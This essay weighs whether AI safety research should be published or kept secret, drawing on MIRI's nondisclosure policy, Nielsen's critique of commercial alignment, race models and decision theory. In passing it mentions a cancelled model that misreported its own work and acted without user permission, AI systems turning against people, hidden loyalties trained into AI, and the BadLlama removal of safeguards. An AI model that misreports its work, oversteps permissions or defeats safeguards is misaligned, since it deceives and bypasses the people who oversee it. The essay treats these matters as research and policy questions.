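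The larger number of capabilities researchers doesn't by itself show that publishing favours capabilities. Suppose there are 100 safety researchers and 1,000 capabilities researchers, and a published trick saves each of them one week in fifty. Capabilities research gains ten times as many weeks, but both fields speed up by the same 2%. If safety needed 20 more years and dangerous AI were 10 years away, the trick would bring safety forward by about five months and dangerous AI by about two and a half. Safety would still come too late, but by slightly less. Publishing would shift the balance towards capabilities only if the trick were more useful to capabilities researchers, and the head count doesn't measure that. However, work that a research trick can't speed up, such as passing laws, would lose about two and a half months.

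Critics of secrecy also use the head count to argue the opposite. If there are a tenth as many safety researchers as capabilities researchers, and they are no more talented, capabilities research would gain only about 10% even if all of them switched to it full time. It should gain much less by accident from their safety papers. If they stopped publishing, safety research might slow down by half, though that figure is a guess. A small group can greatly speed up a much larger one only if its results are unusually useful, so the case for secrecy requires evidence that safety results are. RLHF is the usual example, but it is disputed.

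The same critics doubt that capabilities researchers are short of ideas. Most machine learning papers lead nowhere, and researchers at the leading companies are busy with their own ideas. They lack knowledge of which ideas work. This fits the case of the wartime physicists who derived the four-factor formula and then did nothing with it. However, the argument supports publishing a speculative forum post more than a paper with experiments, because experiments show which ideas work.

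Even speculation may do harm. In November 2026, Cameron D. cited prospect theory as a new line of thinking that transformed economics, a field full of experts. Two psychologists developed the theory, which describes how people actually choose between risky options. Cameron D. also accepts that good ideas tend to spread beyond their intended audience. Obscurity protects them less than it used to, since a company can now have AI agents search years of forum posts for neglected ideas. None of this shows how often safety researchers think of something the companies have missed, since thousands of other outsiders may have failed to produce such an idea.

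Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made a narrower case in 2023, which *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* quotes at length. Soares supports interpretability research, but if researchers come to understand AI systems well enough to significantly advance the capabilities frontier, he wants them to keep that research closed.

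Publishing interpretability research becomes more worrying as the research succeeds. While researchers can explain little about how models work, they have little that needs withholding. But by the time they find something dangerous, hundreds of people may have learned their methods from open papers and be able to take the next step themselves. This is a reason to start withholding the research early, before anyone knows whether that is necessary.

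Justin Shovelain and Elliot Mckernon of Convergence Analysis, a research group, suggest that worried researchers move to safer topics or safer parts of interpretability, or share results only with selected people. By contrast, *I Would Have Solved Alignment* argues that nobody can work out how to build a safe general intelligence without learning a lot about how to build one at all, so researchers who avoid everything with implications for capabilities will avoid the work most likely to succeed.

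A commenter on the same essay gives another reason to withhold research. Suppose a researcher has an idea that will matter a great deal if it is true, and that anyone building very powerful AI would have to discover. If the idea is true, somebody else will eventually publish it, so the researcher can wait until then to discuss the safety work that depends on it. Researchers usually justify publishing by saying that others will find the result anyway, but here that is a reason to wait. The argument holds only if the safety work can wait too. If that work takes five years and the idea comes out two years before the dangerous system, the work won't be finished in time.

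### Two organisations that tried it

In 2018 MIRI announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". It would keep results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety. At the end of 2020 MIRI reported that the main line of research it had kept private had largely failed.

The practice continued after that research ended. *I Would Have Solved Alignment* quotes an unnamed researcher who thought that "we were overly cautious with infosec" (information security). The researcher is Thomas Kwa, who worked at MIRI from September 2022 to September 2023 and describes that year in a published conversation, *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023).

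Soares loosely mentored a small team, including Kwa, that was trying to understand idealised forms of goal-directed thinking. The point of the project was to absorb Soares's way of thinking, but he kept most of his detailed ideas from the team because he thought those ideas were close to insights about capabilities. According to Kwa, the fear was that this way of thinking would spread from the team to other safety researchers, and from them to OpenAI. Soares also thought the team would probably fail whatever he told them, so sharing more wasn't worth the risk.

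The team could share its own ideas freely but needed Soares's approval to share his. In practice, nobody could separate the two. Before telling an outsider anything, team members would have had to trace which ideas came from which, and Kwa says this discouraged them from sharing at all.

Kwa now thinks that the team had too little evidence for the fear and should have shared more. A stuck team probably has no dangerous results, and is the kind that most needs advice. When they finally talked to an outside researcher, he pointed out so many problems that Kwa would have left earlier if Kwa had heard them sooner. The most important was that the team's ideas were too similar to other computer scientists' for many easy discoveries to remain. Kwa had joined partly in the hope that Soares understood dangers everyone else was neglecting, but then found that the Alignment Research Center, another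 nonprofit, was already thinking about them.

This is one person's account of one project, and secrecy was not its only problem. The team had little research experience, saw Soares for only about one week in six, and struggled to find problems that were both relevant and solvable. Kwa says only that the project would more likely have succeeded with full access to Soares's ideas. Still, the account shows how a rule meant for one person's dangerous insights came to cover nearly everything.

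In 2024 MIRI put policy work and public communication ahead of technical research, and it has since campaigned for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Nondisclosure matters less for an organisation that mainly works to persuade people.

Conjecture, an AI company in London, announced an information hazard policy in 2022. The policy divided projects into secret, private and public, and staff could discuss a secret project only with specific people. It still allowed publishing, and Conjecture released interpretability research the same year. Outsiders can't easily tell whether either organisation's policy kept anything dangerous from the companies building AI, because they would have to know what the organisation withheld and whether somebody else found it.

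### What closed research costs

Researchers who withhold their work lose criticism, and Kwa's year shows how damaging that can be. Transformer's December 2025 article on insularity describes a milder version of the same problem across the field. Safety researchers mostly read and fund one another, and some specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability reinvent existing methods because they ignore the usual academic venues. The article also cites researchers who fear that a close-knit group worried about rogue AI will see signs of it too readily, as scientists fifty years ago who hoped to teach apes language read too much into the apes' behavior.

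Most of the people in that article publish their work on forums and as preprints, so the article is only indirect evidence about secrecy. But if a field that posts its work openly still gets too little scrutiny, a field that showed its work only to trusted colleagues would probably get even less, because trusted colleagues tend to share the researcher's assumptions.

Privacy sometimes improves criticism. Bostrom mentions a study of the committee that sets American interest rates. After the committee began publishing detailed transcripts of its meetings, members voiced less dissent and the quality of debate seemed to fall. Researchers may likewise be franker about a half-finished idea in a closed meeting. But a researcher who follows the strictest advice and tells nobody gets no criticism from colleagues, unlike the committee's members, who could still argue with each other in private.

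Secrecy also keeps safety research from the people who most need it, which is the main complaint in *I Would Have Solved Alignment*. If safety researchers hide their methods from the companies that build the most powerful systems, those companies will build the systems without those methods. Private sharing could solve part of this problem, but only for companies the researchers trust, which may not be the ones whose systems most need improving.

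The public also loses when safety research is withheld. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, from April 2026, argues that AI safety work has traditionally excluded ordinary people by design, even though politicians respond to what they think their voters want. Someone who hopes governments will slow AI down has a reason to want evidence of danger published, even if the methods stay private.

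Another reason for suspicion, according to Bostrom, is that policies restricting information have often served special interests. In AI, companies decide what their own safety staff may publish. DeepMind and OpenAI tightened their rules from about 2022, according to Transformer, and a former OpenAI employee describes an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers for anything unflattering. Most comments from outside the research team were about appearances rather than rigour. Staff began to avoid projects they did not expect to pass review, so some research was never done.

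Another former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the bar was much lower for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its dangers. A norm of withholding by default would give a company like this a respectable reason to hold back an embarrassing result. Outsiders could not read the paper, so they would find it hard to tell whether the company withheld it because the method was dangerous or to avoid bad publicity.

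## The case that safety work speeds up dangerous AI even when it succeeds

A company that keeps its safety research secret still uses the results in its products. If the results make AI more useful, customers and investors pay for more of it, and the research speeds up AI even if no outsider reads it. People who hold this view don't expect secrecy to solve much. They think the problem is the research itself, or how much of it is done compared with other ways of making the world safer.

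### Safety that sells

Michael Nielsen, a physicist at the Astera Institute who wrote a book about neural networks, has developed this argument over several years. He attended OpenAI's founding meeting in 2015 and then stopped working on neural networks. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, called practical *alignment* work, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, "extremely accelerationist". He compared ChatGPT with Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, which quickly learned from users to post racial slurs and deny the Holocaust. Nielsen thought that if ChatGPT had behaved like that, newspapers would still be giving AI little coverage.

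*ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) describes alignment work as "market-supplied safety", which companies provide because it is profitable. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) says that nearly all the alignment work at the leading companies also serves their business goals. RLHF and Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a written list of principles, both make a model do what customers want and make it more acceptable to governments and the press. The product then sells, and the money pays for stronger models and more alignment researchers, who make the next product easier to sell.

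This kind of acceleration can happen without anyone learning how to build stronger AI. A method that stops a model from insulting people doesn't make it more capable, but a bank that would never have used the old version may now buy the new one. The method raises demand, which increases *a* in the inequality *a* × *r* > *s*. A researcher who checks a paper only for ideas that capabilities researchers could copy would miss this effect.

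Nielsen thinks markets supply safety well when harm is quick, visible and falls on customers. Airline deaths per passenger have fallen roughly fifty-fold in fifty years, largely because crashes cost airlines and manufacturers so much. Markets did badly with asbestos, which took decades to kill people, and with air pollution, which mostly harms people who didn't buy the product. Nielsen expects much of the harm from superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks) to take a long time to show and to be hard to blame on any one company.

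### Safe matches

Nielsen claims that any deep understanding of the world, including whatever such AI would discover, serves both good and bad ends. Quantum mechanics gave people semiconductors and much of modern molecular biology, but it also helped them build nuclear weapons. He doesn't see how they could have had those benefits without the weapons. Similarly, the understanding of viruses an AI system would need to design a gene therapy includes much of what it would need to design a dangerous virus.

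Nielsen worries most about what he calls "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple technologies that could end humanity. Nobody knows whether any exist. Bostrom called the idea that they do the vulnerable world hypothesis. Nielsen thinks it is probably true, though he admits well-informed people have very different intuitions about it. If it is true, AI that speeds up science will also speed up the discovery of such recipes. Even an obedient system would give its users too much power, so Nielsen thinks people worry too much about whether AI will escape human control.

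Guardrails on one system don't prevent this, because other people can remove them or build systems without them. A group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt spent a few hundred dollars retraining an openly released model so that it gave far more help with making pandemic agents. Armies, some companies and some hobbyists will want models without guardrails. Nielsen also points out that making AI safe, unlike understanding the world, has no fixed target, because people have to agree on what counts as safe.

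Nielsen compares alignment to making matches "safe". People deal with fire by making the world around the match safer, rather than by inventing a match that lights candles but not curtains. As of 2014, the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety, including better materials, building codes and ways of detecting fires. Nielsen uses the term *external alignment* for this kind of work, which makes the world outside a system safer.

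The evidence about guardrails is strongest for models that anyone can download and retrain. A company that keeps its model on its own computers has much more control over it. Nielsen would answer that others will eventually build an equivalent as computing gets cheaper and ideas spread, and he is probably right. But guardrails still give people time, and a few years could be very valuable if people used them to build defences. He goes too far when he calls a powerful and stably aligned AI system an oxymoron.

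Nielsen would rather see money and talent go into external alignment. His examples in biology include wearable devices that detect infectious threats and respond immediately, and buildings designed to keep pathogens out. He also wants ways to monitor for danger that don't give too much power to the people doing the monitoring. For example, a DNA synthesis company could check encrypted orders for dangerous sequences without reading them, and weapons inspectors could confirm facts about a warhead without learning its design. He places this work in the tradition of differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

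He admits that nobody is close to a convincing programme, and that external alignment is slower and far more expensive than technical alignment. He still wants some technical alignment work. In 2023 he was "genuinely torn" about whether people should do it, since it might be the only way to make AI safe and might also hasten a disaster. In later essays he argues more firmly that the field has its priorities wrong, but he doesn't tell everyone to stop technical work.

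### The climber and the chalk

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) reach a harsher conclusion in *AI Safety*. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk to improve her grip. If she falls now, she will break a few bones. Giving her the chalk would be wrong, because she would climb higher before falling and the fall might kill her.

The argument about AI has four premises:

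1. AI will have a serious safety failure at some point.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power that we should expect AI to have reached at its first failure.
4. We shouldn't do what we expect to make things worse.

It follows that we shouldn't provide the safety measures. The argument doesn't apply to all safety measures, though. Sterilising a scalpel, for example, doesn't lead to more dangerous scalpels.

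The argument depends most on its first premise. Suppose that without safety work, AI is certain to fail early and do 10 units of harm, and that with safety work, any failure would come later and do 100. If failure is certain either way, safety work makes the harm ten times greater. But if safety work also cuts the chance of ever failing to 5%, the expected harm is 0.05 × 100 = 5, and the work was worth doing. With these numbers, safety work helps whenever it brings the chance of failure below 10%. If a late failure would do 10,000 units of harm, safety work has to bring the chance below 0.1%.

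Cappelen and colleagues therefore argue that safety would have to become almost perfect, which they think unlikely. Safety measures depend on fallible people and devices, such as regulators, programmers and off switches. Safety also requires precision, which gets harder as the target shrinks, whereas destruction requires none. Even if AI itself could be used to improve safety as fast, on average, as the danger grows, safety would sometimes fall behind, and with very powerful AI one lapse could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

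These are good reasons to doubt that safety will be perfect, but they don't make failure certain. In a later reply to critics of a follow-up paper, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne write that they don't take their challenges "to prove that alignment will fail", only to make success less likely. The climbing argument requires a stronger claim. It also depends on what counts as a failure. The 2024 paper suggests an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people. It is easy to believe that AI will one day cause such an event, but much harder to be sure that it will cause human extinction, and the paper says that nobody can be sure of that.

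Other critics might accept that the climber will fall and try to soften the landing. Cappelen and colleagues answer that the same human weaknesses limit these efforts too, and that undoing damage is usually harder than preventing it. They also worry that some of these measures would delay failure until AI is more powerful. But they allow an exception for measures like fixing handles to the cliff. The handles would help the climber get higher, but they might be worth having because she could also grab one as she falls.

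The remaining replies concern more than the first fall. One is that a worse accident teaches people more, so they will be better at preventing the next one. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if chalk is bad for one climb, it is bad for every climb. Another reply is that the benefits of AI might outweigh even a final catastrophe. They think this is too speculative to gamble on.

They have more trouble with a case of their own. A terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. You can save only the village. If you do, the first attack will kill 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but obviously you should save the village. So minimising the size of the first disaster is the wrong goal when the later ones will happen anyway.

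Cappelen and colleagues reply that the later disasters may not be certain, since losing the village might frighten the town into protecting itself. They add that if AI seems safe, it will attract more funding, which could make the worst disaster happen sooner. Both replies are reasonable, but they depend on how governments and investors react to accidents, which the four premises don't cover.

The follow-up paper, *AI Survival Stories* by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, argues, as Sterri and Skjelbred explain in *Automation and Its Discontents*, that preventing accidents may increase existential risk because people who have seen no accidents are less likely to support a ban on research into more powerful AI. Sterri and Skjelbred find this plausible but doubt that accidents will build that support. Companies can describe a small accident as a glitch they have fixed, and a dangerous system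 might behave well until it is too powerful to stop. They also think it may be wrong to let people come to harm for an uncertain political benefit. Cappelen and colleagues answer that they want people to make use of accidents, and that their proposal doesn't support causing or allowing them. If so, people can follow their advice and still do safety research.

They also say that the more widely the economy uses AI, the harder it will be to get rid of. Releasing AI products may therefore be hard to reverse, even if the research behind them is never published. A team could in principle delete a secret safety method from every computer it owns, but it couldn't easily persuade thousands of businesses to give up the products that the method made possible.

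### No result is safe by itself

Andrew Critch, one of the two researchers who listed the side effects of safety research in 2020, argues more broadly in *Safety isn't safety without a social model* (2024) that no technical advance is safe in itself, because its effect depends on who uses it and what for. For example, the user of an AI system that faithfully obeys them can ask it to help write the code for a more dangerous system. Critch notes that this once seemed extremely far-fetched and is now standard practice.

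Critch also thinks safety and alignment advances "almost always shorten AI timelines", meaning they bring powerful AI closer. Companies put them into products almost at once, and into the tools their own developers use. Their use in developer tools could speed up AI even if the company sold nothing.

But Critch doesn't think faster is always worse. If computer chips accumulate while AI research stalls, a later discovery could use all of them at once, and the jump in capabilities might be more dangerous than steady progress. Critch was glad that OpenAI released GPT-4 quickly, because it helped the public understand what was happening. Critch advises working out who will receive a result and what they will do with it, which is hard to do for a published paper.

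One commenter accepted that an obedient AI system could do terrible things for the wrong people, but thought this might be a much smaller problem than AI that nobody can direct. If so, it makes sense to work on obedience without predicting every use, even if the work speeds up AI. This seems right, within limits. Critch shows that alignment research can do harm, but says little about how often it does more harm than good.

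Safety work might be most dangerous when it partly succeeds. David Krueger, Critch's co-author in 2020, calls this the "ditch of danger" in a talk, *Sociotechnical AI safety*. Nobody wants to deploy a badly aligned system, because it isn't useful. A somewhat better aligned one does valuable work, but its developers still don't know whether they can trust it. Krueger imagines a system that would earn its owner a billion dollars and has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. With about eight billion people alive, that is an expected 8,000 deaths. The owner gets all of the money and bears almost none of the risk, so many owners would probably deploy it.

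### When safer technology makes a race more dangerous

People sometimes respond to a safer technology by taking more risks with it, which economists call *risk compensation*. The added risk usually cancels only part of the safety benefit, as it probably does with seat belts. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) shows how competition could increase risk-taking enough to outweigh the benefit.

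Stafford and colleagues model two states racing for a technology that would give one of them a decisive advantage. In each round, a state can wait and learn more, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version offers a better chance of winning but carries a higher risk of disaster, which would hurt both states. The harm to each state is 1 from a disaster, 0 from winning, and *e* from losing, where *e* is a number between 0 and 1 that they call *enmity*. If *e* is 0.3, losing is 30% as bad as a disaster.

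Suppose the two states are level. Each time a state tries the weaker version, there is a 45% chance that it wins, a 5% chance of disaster and a 50% chance that nothing happens. With the powerful version, the chance that nothing happens is only 5%. After each round, each state has a 25% chance of learning to use the technology without risk. Two of Stafford and colleagues' graphs use these settings. Solving the model with them gives the following results, assuming the states settle on the least dangerous course that neither has a reason to abandon.

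| Risk of disaster each time a state tries the powerful version | Overall risk if *e* = 0.3 | Overall risk if *e* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 9% | 23% |
| 20% | 21% | 21% |
| 8% | 8% | 8% |

When enmity is low and the powerful version has a 22% risk, both states use the weaker one. If researchers then cut the risk to 20%, both switch to the powerful version, and the overall risk more than doubles. Researchers would have to cut the powerful version's risk to about 8% to make the race as safe as it was at the start. When enmity is high, the states use the powerful version in every row, so each cut in its risk lowers the overall risk.

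This gives researchers a reason to hold back half-finished safety results even if nobody could learn anything about capabilities from them. Stafford and colleagues suggest that it is sometimes better to share safety research only once it can substantially reduce the danger. They also suggest working on the safety of less powerful AI systems, so that states choose those instead. But if rivals are already reckless, researchers should share what they have.

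The numbers in the table are illustrative, and the model describes states and weapons, not companies selling chatbots. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents a closely related model and calls a net increase in risk "highly unlikely" in practice, because that result requires restrictive assumptions. More often, competitors in that model offset some or all of the safety gain by building riskier systems. As in the table, small improvements help most when companies are already careless.

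Risk compensation matters for AI only if fear of disaster is holding developers back. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate, and they risk a disaster whenever AI gets ahead of safety research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises the result as the firms racing forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. If that is right, making AI less risky could encourage a race. But in the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a catastrophe hurts every player equally whoever causes it, so it doesn't affect their decisions, and they race no matter how bad it would be. A safety improvement then can't lead them to take more risk, because they were already ignoring the risk.

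There is a little evidence from people playing such games. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players turned to unsafe development when they fell behind. Similarly, in Stafford and colleagues' model, a state that is behind but still has a chance may take more risks than one that is level. This suggests that a company's position in the race may affect its caution at least as much as how far safety research has advanced, though a laboratory game is very different from a real company.

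### What companies would do anyway

The climbing argument assumes that a climber without chalk stays near the ground, meaning that companies without safety work would hold back from building more powerful AI. One commenter on Cappelen and colleagues' paper admitted that the argument counted against the commenter's own alignment proposals, but pointed out that people seem to be rushing ahead without any promising alignment methods. If companies will build very powerful AI regardless, withholding safety work doesn't prevent the danger.

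Nielsen could reply that Tay shows customers won't put up with badly behaved AI. But this creates a problem for his argument, because if customers will pay for this kind of safety, companies would have developed it without help from people who worry about extinction. Nielsen says that Tay's failure gave OpenAI and Anthropic a reason to develop their methods. The worried researchers could therefore have sped up AI by years or by almost nothing, and the dispute over RLHF is largely about which.

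If the answer is "almost nothing", commercially useful alignment work does little harm, but it also adds little good beyond what companies would have paid for anyway. A person who wants to reduce existential risk should still look for work that companies underfund. So Nielsen may be right about what people should fund even if he overstates how much alignment researchers have sped up AI.

Neglecting alignment would also leave the risk of losing control of AI systems unaddressed. Systems that already ran factories and power stations could turn against people without discovering a recipe for ruin, and better defences against engineered diseases wouldn't stop them. Nielsen accepts that any solution has to include technical alignment. If companies are going to build these systems anyway, a method that keeps them under control could remove a lot of risk, even if it also meant they arrived several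 months sooner.

Some safety research has little commercial value. Another commenter on Critch's essay gave two examples of technical work that seems overwhelmingly positive: testing models for dangerous abilities, and BadLlama, a project that stripped the safeguards from an open Meta model to show how easily it could be done. Neither makes a product better, and both may make customers and governments more cautious. Similarly, publishing evidence that AI development should stop gives developers a reason to stop.

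Even tests can help sales, because a company whose model passes can advertise the result. Cappelen and colleagues' point about funding also applies to any evidence that makes AI look safe. A test is less likely to have this effect if it is hard to pass and a company whose model fails has to delay the release.

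## The case for publishing: knowledge helps later decision-makers

The people who will make the most important decisions about AI may not be in office yet, and nobody can be sure what they will need to know. Publishing safety research lets them find it later, whereas a company's private results may disappear when the company fails or its staff move on. Mistakes in published research are also more likely to be found, because people outside the company can check it.

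Knowledge also gives people more options. A government that can't tell whether a model deceives its users has to ban the model or take the risk. With a good test, the government could approve honest models and reject the others. On this view, the permanence of publication is mostly good.

The benefit could be large even if each paper contributes very little. Suppose existential risk will be 5 percentage points lower if a government makes the right decision than if it makes the wrong one, and a set of papers raises the chance of the right decision by 2 percentage points. The papers then reduce existential risk by 0.1 percentage points. If speeding AI up adds 0.01 points of risk per month, publishing them lowers risk on balance as long as it speeds AI up by less than ten months. These figures are made up and can't settle the question, but they show why people who favour publishing don't worry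 much about a few weeks of acceleration.

### Why a rational person accepts free information

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. A gambler who knows only that a champion jockey will ride a horse can correctly work out the horse's chances from that fact, but would do better to learn about the horse's health and the state of the track before betting. Torsell (2024) explains in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* how the statistician I. J. Good answered Ayer in a 1967 note.

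Good proved that a rational person who can look at some evidence for free, and then choose, never expects to do worse than by choosing straight away. Without the evidence, the person must pick one act and live with it whatever the truth turns out to be. With it, they can pick the best act for each possible finding, and they can still pick the original act every time if they like. In symbols,

Σ P(*E*) × max EU(*A* | *E*) ≥ max Σ P(*E*) × EU(*A* | *E*).

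The sums run over the possible findings *E*, P(*E*) is the probability of each, and EU(*A* | *E*) is the expected value of act *A* after that finding. "Max" means that the person takes the best act, choosing after the finding on the left side and before it on the right. Fisher's planner gains for the same reason by leaving land wild until the facts are known.

The two sides are equal if the same act is best whatever the evidence turns out to be. So under the theorem, research that couldn't change anybody's decision has no value.

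Other people had found much the same proof before Good. Frank Ramsey wrote one in a two-page note but never published it, and Brian Skyrms came across it in an archive in 1986. Janina Hosiasson, a Polish logician, published closely related arguments in 1931, and Torsell thinks later scholars neglected them. Leonard Savage proved the theorem independently in 1954. Ramsey's note was of little use while it was unpublished, but Hosiasson's paper shows that people may overlook a published result too.

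The theorem assumes that gathering the evidence takes no money, time or other resources, and that the person draws the right conclusions from it and acts on them. It also assumes that seeing the evidence doesn't change what the acts are worth. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography. They would prefer the novel, but not if they first read a summary that names the villain. One commenter replies that reading a novel with a known ending is a different act.

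In another of Schwarz's cases, a psychologist predicts which of two boxes you would pick if you knew nothing about them, and puts a dollar in that one. You are then offered a note that names the box with the dollar, and you think the note is 90% likely to be right. If you ignore the note, you can expect to get the dollar. If you read it, you will follow it and expect only 90 cents. The example depends on a disputed theory of rational choice and an unusually good psychologist, but knowing less can also leave someone better off in ordinary situations where other people respond to what that person knows.

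### The regulator and the rival

Suppose a regulator thinks a model is safe with probability 0.7. Approving it is worth 10 if it is safe and costs 40 if it isn't. Approval without more information is worth

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5,

so the regulator refuses and gets 0. Then a safety team publishes a perfect test. The regulator approves the model only if it passes, which is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. The test doesn't have to be perfect to help. If it gives the right answer nine times in ten, it is worth 5.1, and it is worth something as long as it is right more than about 63% of the time.

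A rival company could also read the paper, use it to improve its own model, and ship sooner. If the expected harm from that is 9, the total is 7 − 9 = −2, and the world would have been better off without the paper.

| What happens | Expected value |
|---|---|
| No test, and the regulator refuses | 0 |
| The regulator alone gets a perfect test | 7 |
| The regulator and the rival both read the paper | −2 |

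Good's theorem still holds here, since the regulator gains 7 by reading the paper once it is out. But the theorem compares choosing with and without information, assuming everyone else behaves the same either way. Publishing informs everyone at once, and some will use the information in ways that harm others. The theorem is therefore a good argument for giving the test to the regulator, but a much weaker one for giving it to the public.

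The answer also depends on what the rival would have done without the paper. If there was a 75% chance that the rival would have found the same method just as soon, the expected harm from the paper is only 2.25, and the net value of publishing is 4.75. But if the regulator can get the test privately, publishing adds only the harm.

### When everybody learns the same thing

Economists have long known that information can be worth a lot to one person and nothing to a community. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) imagines an outsider who could tell everyone in a community which of several possible futures was coming. A trader who learned this early could get rich at the expense of the others. But if people can only trade what they already have, and can't produce anything different, telling all of them adds nothing to the total. Hirshleifer concluded that a community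 of identical people should pay nothing for the news.

Knowledge can even do harm, by making insurance impossible. Suppose one farmer's crop will be worth 100 in a wet year and nothing in a dry one, and a neighbour's crop does the opposite. If wet and dry years are equally likely, both would happily agree to split the proceeds and take 50 each. But if a perfect forecast arrives before they agree, the farmer with the valuable crop has no reason to share. Before the forecast, each farmer therefore faces an even chance of 100 or nothing instead of a certain 50.

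AI companies could be in a similar position. If they don't know who will build the most powerful system, they might all agree to share the profits or the cost of precautions, but the leader might refuse once everyone knows who it is. However, safety research usually lets people do something different, such as fix a model before release. Hirshleifer's result of zero doesn't apply when people can change what they produce, so the example is a reason for caution about some kinds of information, not a case against publishing in general.

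*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) studies one of the more worrying kinds of knowledge, how far along each competitor is. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a number μ (mu), and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works properly instead of causing a disaster. Winning without a disaster is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and seeing another team succeed is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When μ is large, differences in capability affect who wins more than skimping on safety does.

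With two teams, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity *e* | μ | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Teams are always safest when they don't know where they stand, because they then gain little on average by cutting corners on safety. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risks. If all teams know each other's positions, the leader is reckless when the runner-up is close behind, because it can stay ahead only by keeping its safety level low.

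But in the last row, where enmity is low and μ is small, it is safer for everyone to know everything than for each team to know only about itself. This exception matters in practice because total ignorance is no longer possible. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues could say that AI researchers were effectively ignorant of their own capabilities, since nobody knew how hard the problem was. AI companies now test their models constantly, so the choice is between private and public knowledge. In the model, which of these is safer depends on how hostile the competitors are and how much they gain by taking risks. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust each other enough to reach an agreement.

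The model is about knowledge of capabilities. A paper on how to make AI systems honest wouldn't necessarily reveal any, but many safety papers do. A report that a company's unreleased model can carry out a week-long hacking task is useful to a regulator, but it also shows every competitor how far behind they are.

### A cancelled launch and a state law

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but less honest than the previous one about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to continue without asking users for permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it wasn't reliable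 enough to release.

OpenAI shelved a new model after internal safety tests, which is good evidence that safety knowledge can change an expensive decision but a weak argument for publishing. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) attributes the concerns to researchers who tested the model inside the company. OpenAI's managers could have acted on those results even if no outsider had heard of them. Published research on detecting deception may have helped the staff design their tests, but how much it helped is unknown.

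Cancelling a launch also doesn't delete the model. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) criticises safety policies that focus on testing models just before public release. Somebody could steal an unreleased model, and the company's staff can use it for further AI research. Brinton wants to limit companies' internal research to publicly released models, partly so that outsiders can see what is going on.

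California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is a clearer example of a policy that depends on publication. The law requires large AI developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and to follow it. The state's attorney general can seek penalties from a company that breaks its own framework. An unpublished framework would be of little use, because employees, journalists and rival companies couldn't compare what a developer does with what it promised.

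But a framework is a plan, and seldom teaches anyone how to build a stronger model. SB 53 therefore supports publishing commitments more than publishing methods. Test results fall between the two. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* argues that companies should report tests of a model before and after they add safeguards. Tests with safeguards show whether the model refuses dangerous requests, while tests without them show what a criminal could do after getting round the safeguards or stealing the model. Governments need to know this to prepare for such misuse.

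### Letting everyone see the research

Some people want far more openness than any law now requires. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes how hard it was for METR to find out about the risk of companies losing control of their AI systems. Each question in METR's questionnaire to the companies needed an obvious connection to that risk. METR could ask whether a model reasoned in a form humans can't read, but not for a detailed description of how the company trained it. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact what they had shared.

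For months, only a small group at METR could discuss all the information. Once they could talk to more people, new considerations and ways of looking at the problem came up. This is a good argument against relying on private sharing, because a small group will miss things that a larger one would notice. An outsider who has to say in advance which facts matter will also miss the dangers nobody has thought of.

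Cotra proposes letting outsiders see nearly everything AI researchers see, including training code and experimental results, and run the same experiments. People would find it easier to agree on which practices were dangerous, and could then check whether a company was using them. Competitors would be especially good at spotting violations and would have a strong incentive to report them. Openness would also make it much harder for a company to train a hidden loyalty to itself into an AI system that a government relied on.

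The idea comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario recommended by the AI Futures Project. In its "Plan A", the United States and China agree to slow AI down, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Both countries can see all the AI research, and if one objects to something the other is doing, they can discuss it and perhaps agree to ban it. Knowledge would then give later decision-makers a choice they don't have now, because a government has to know about a training method before it can propose a ban.

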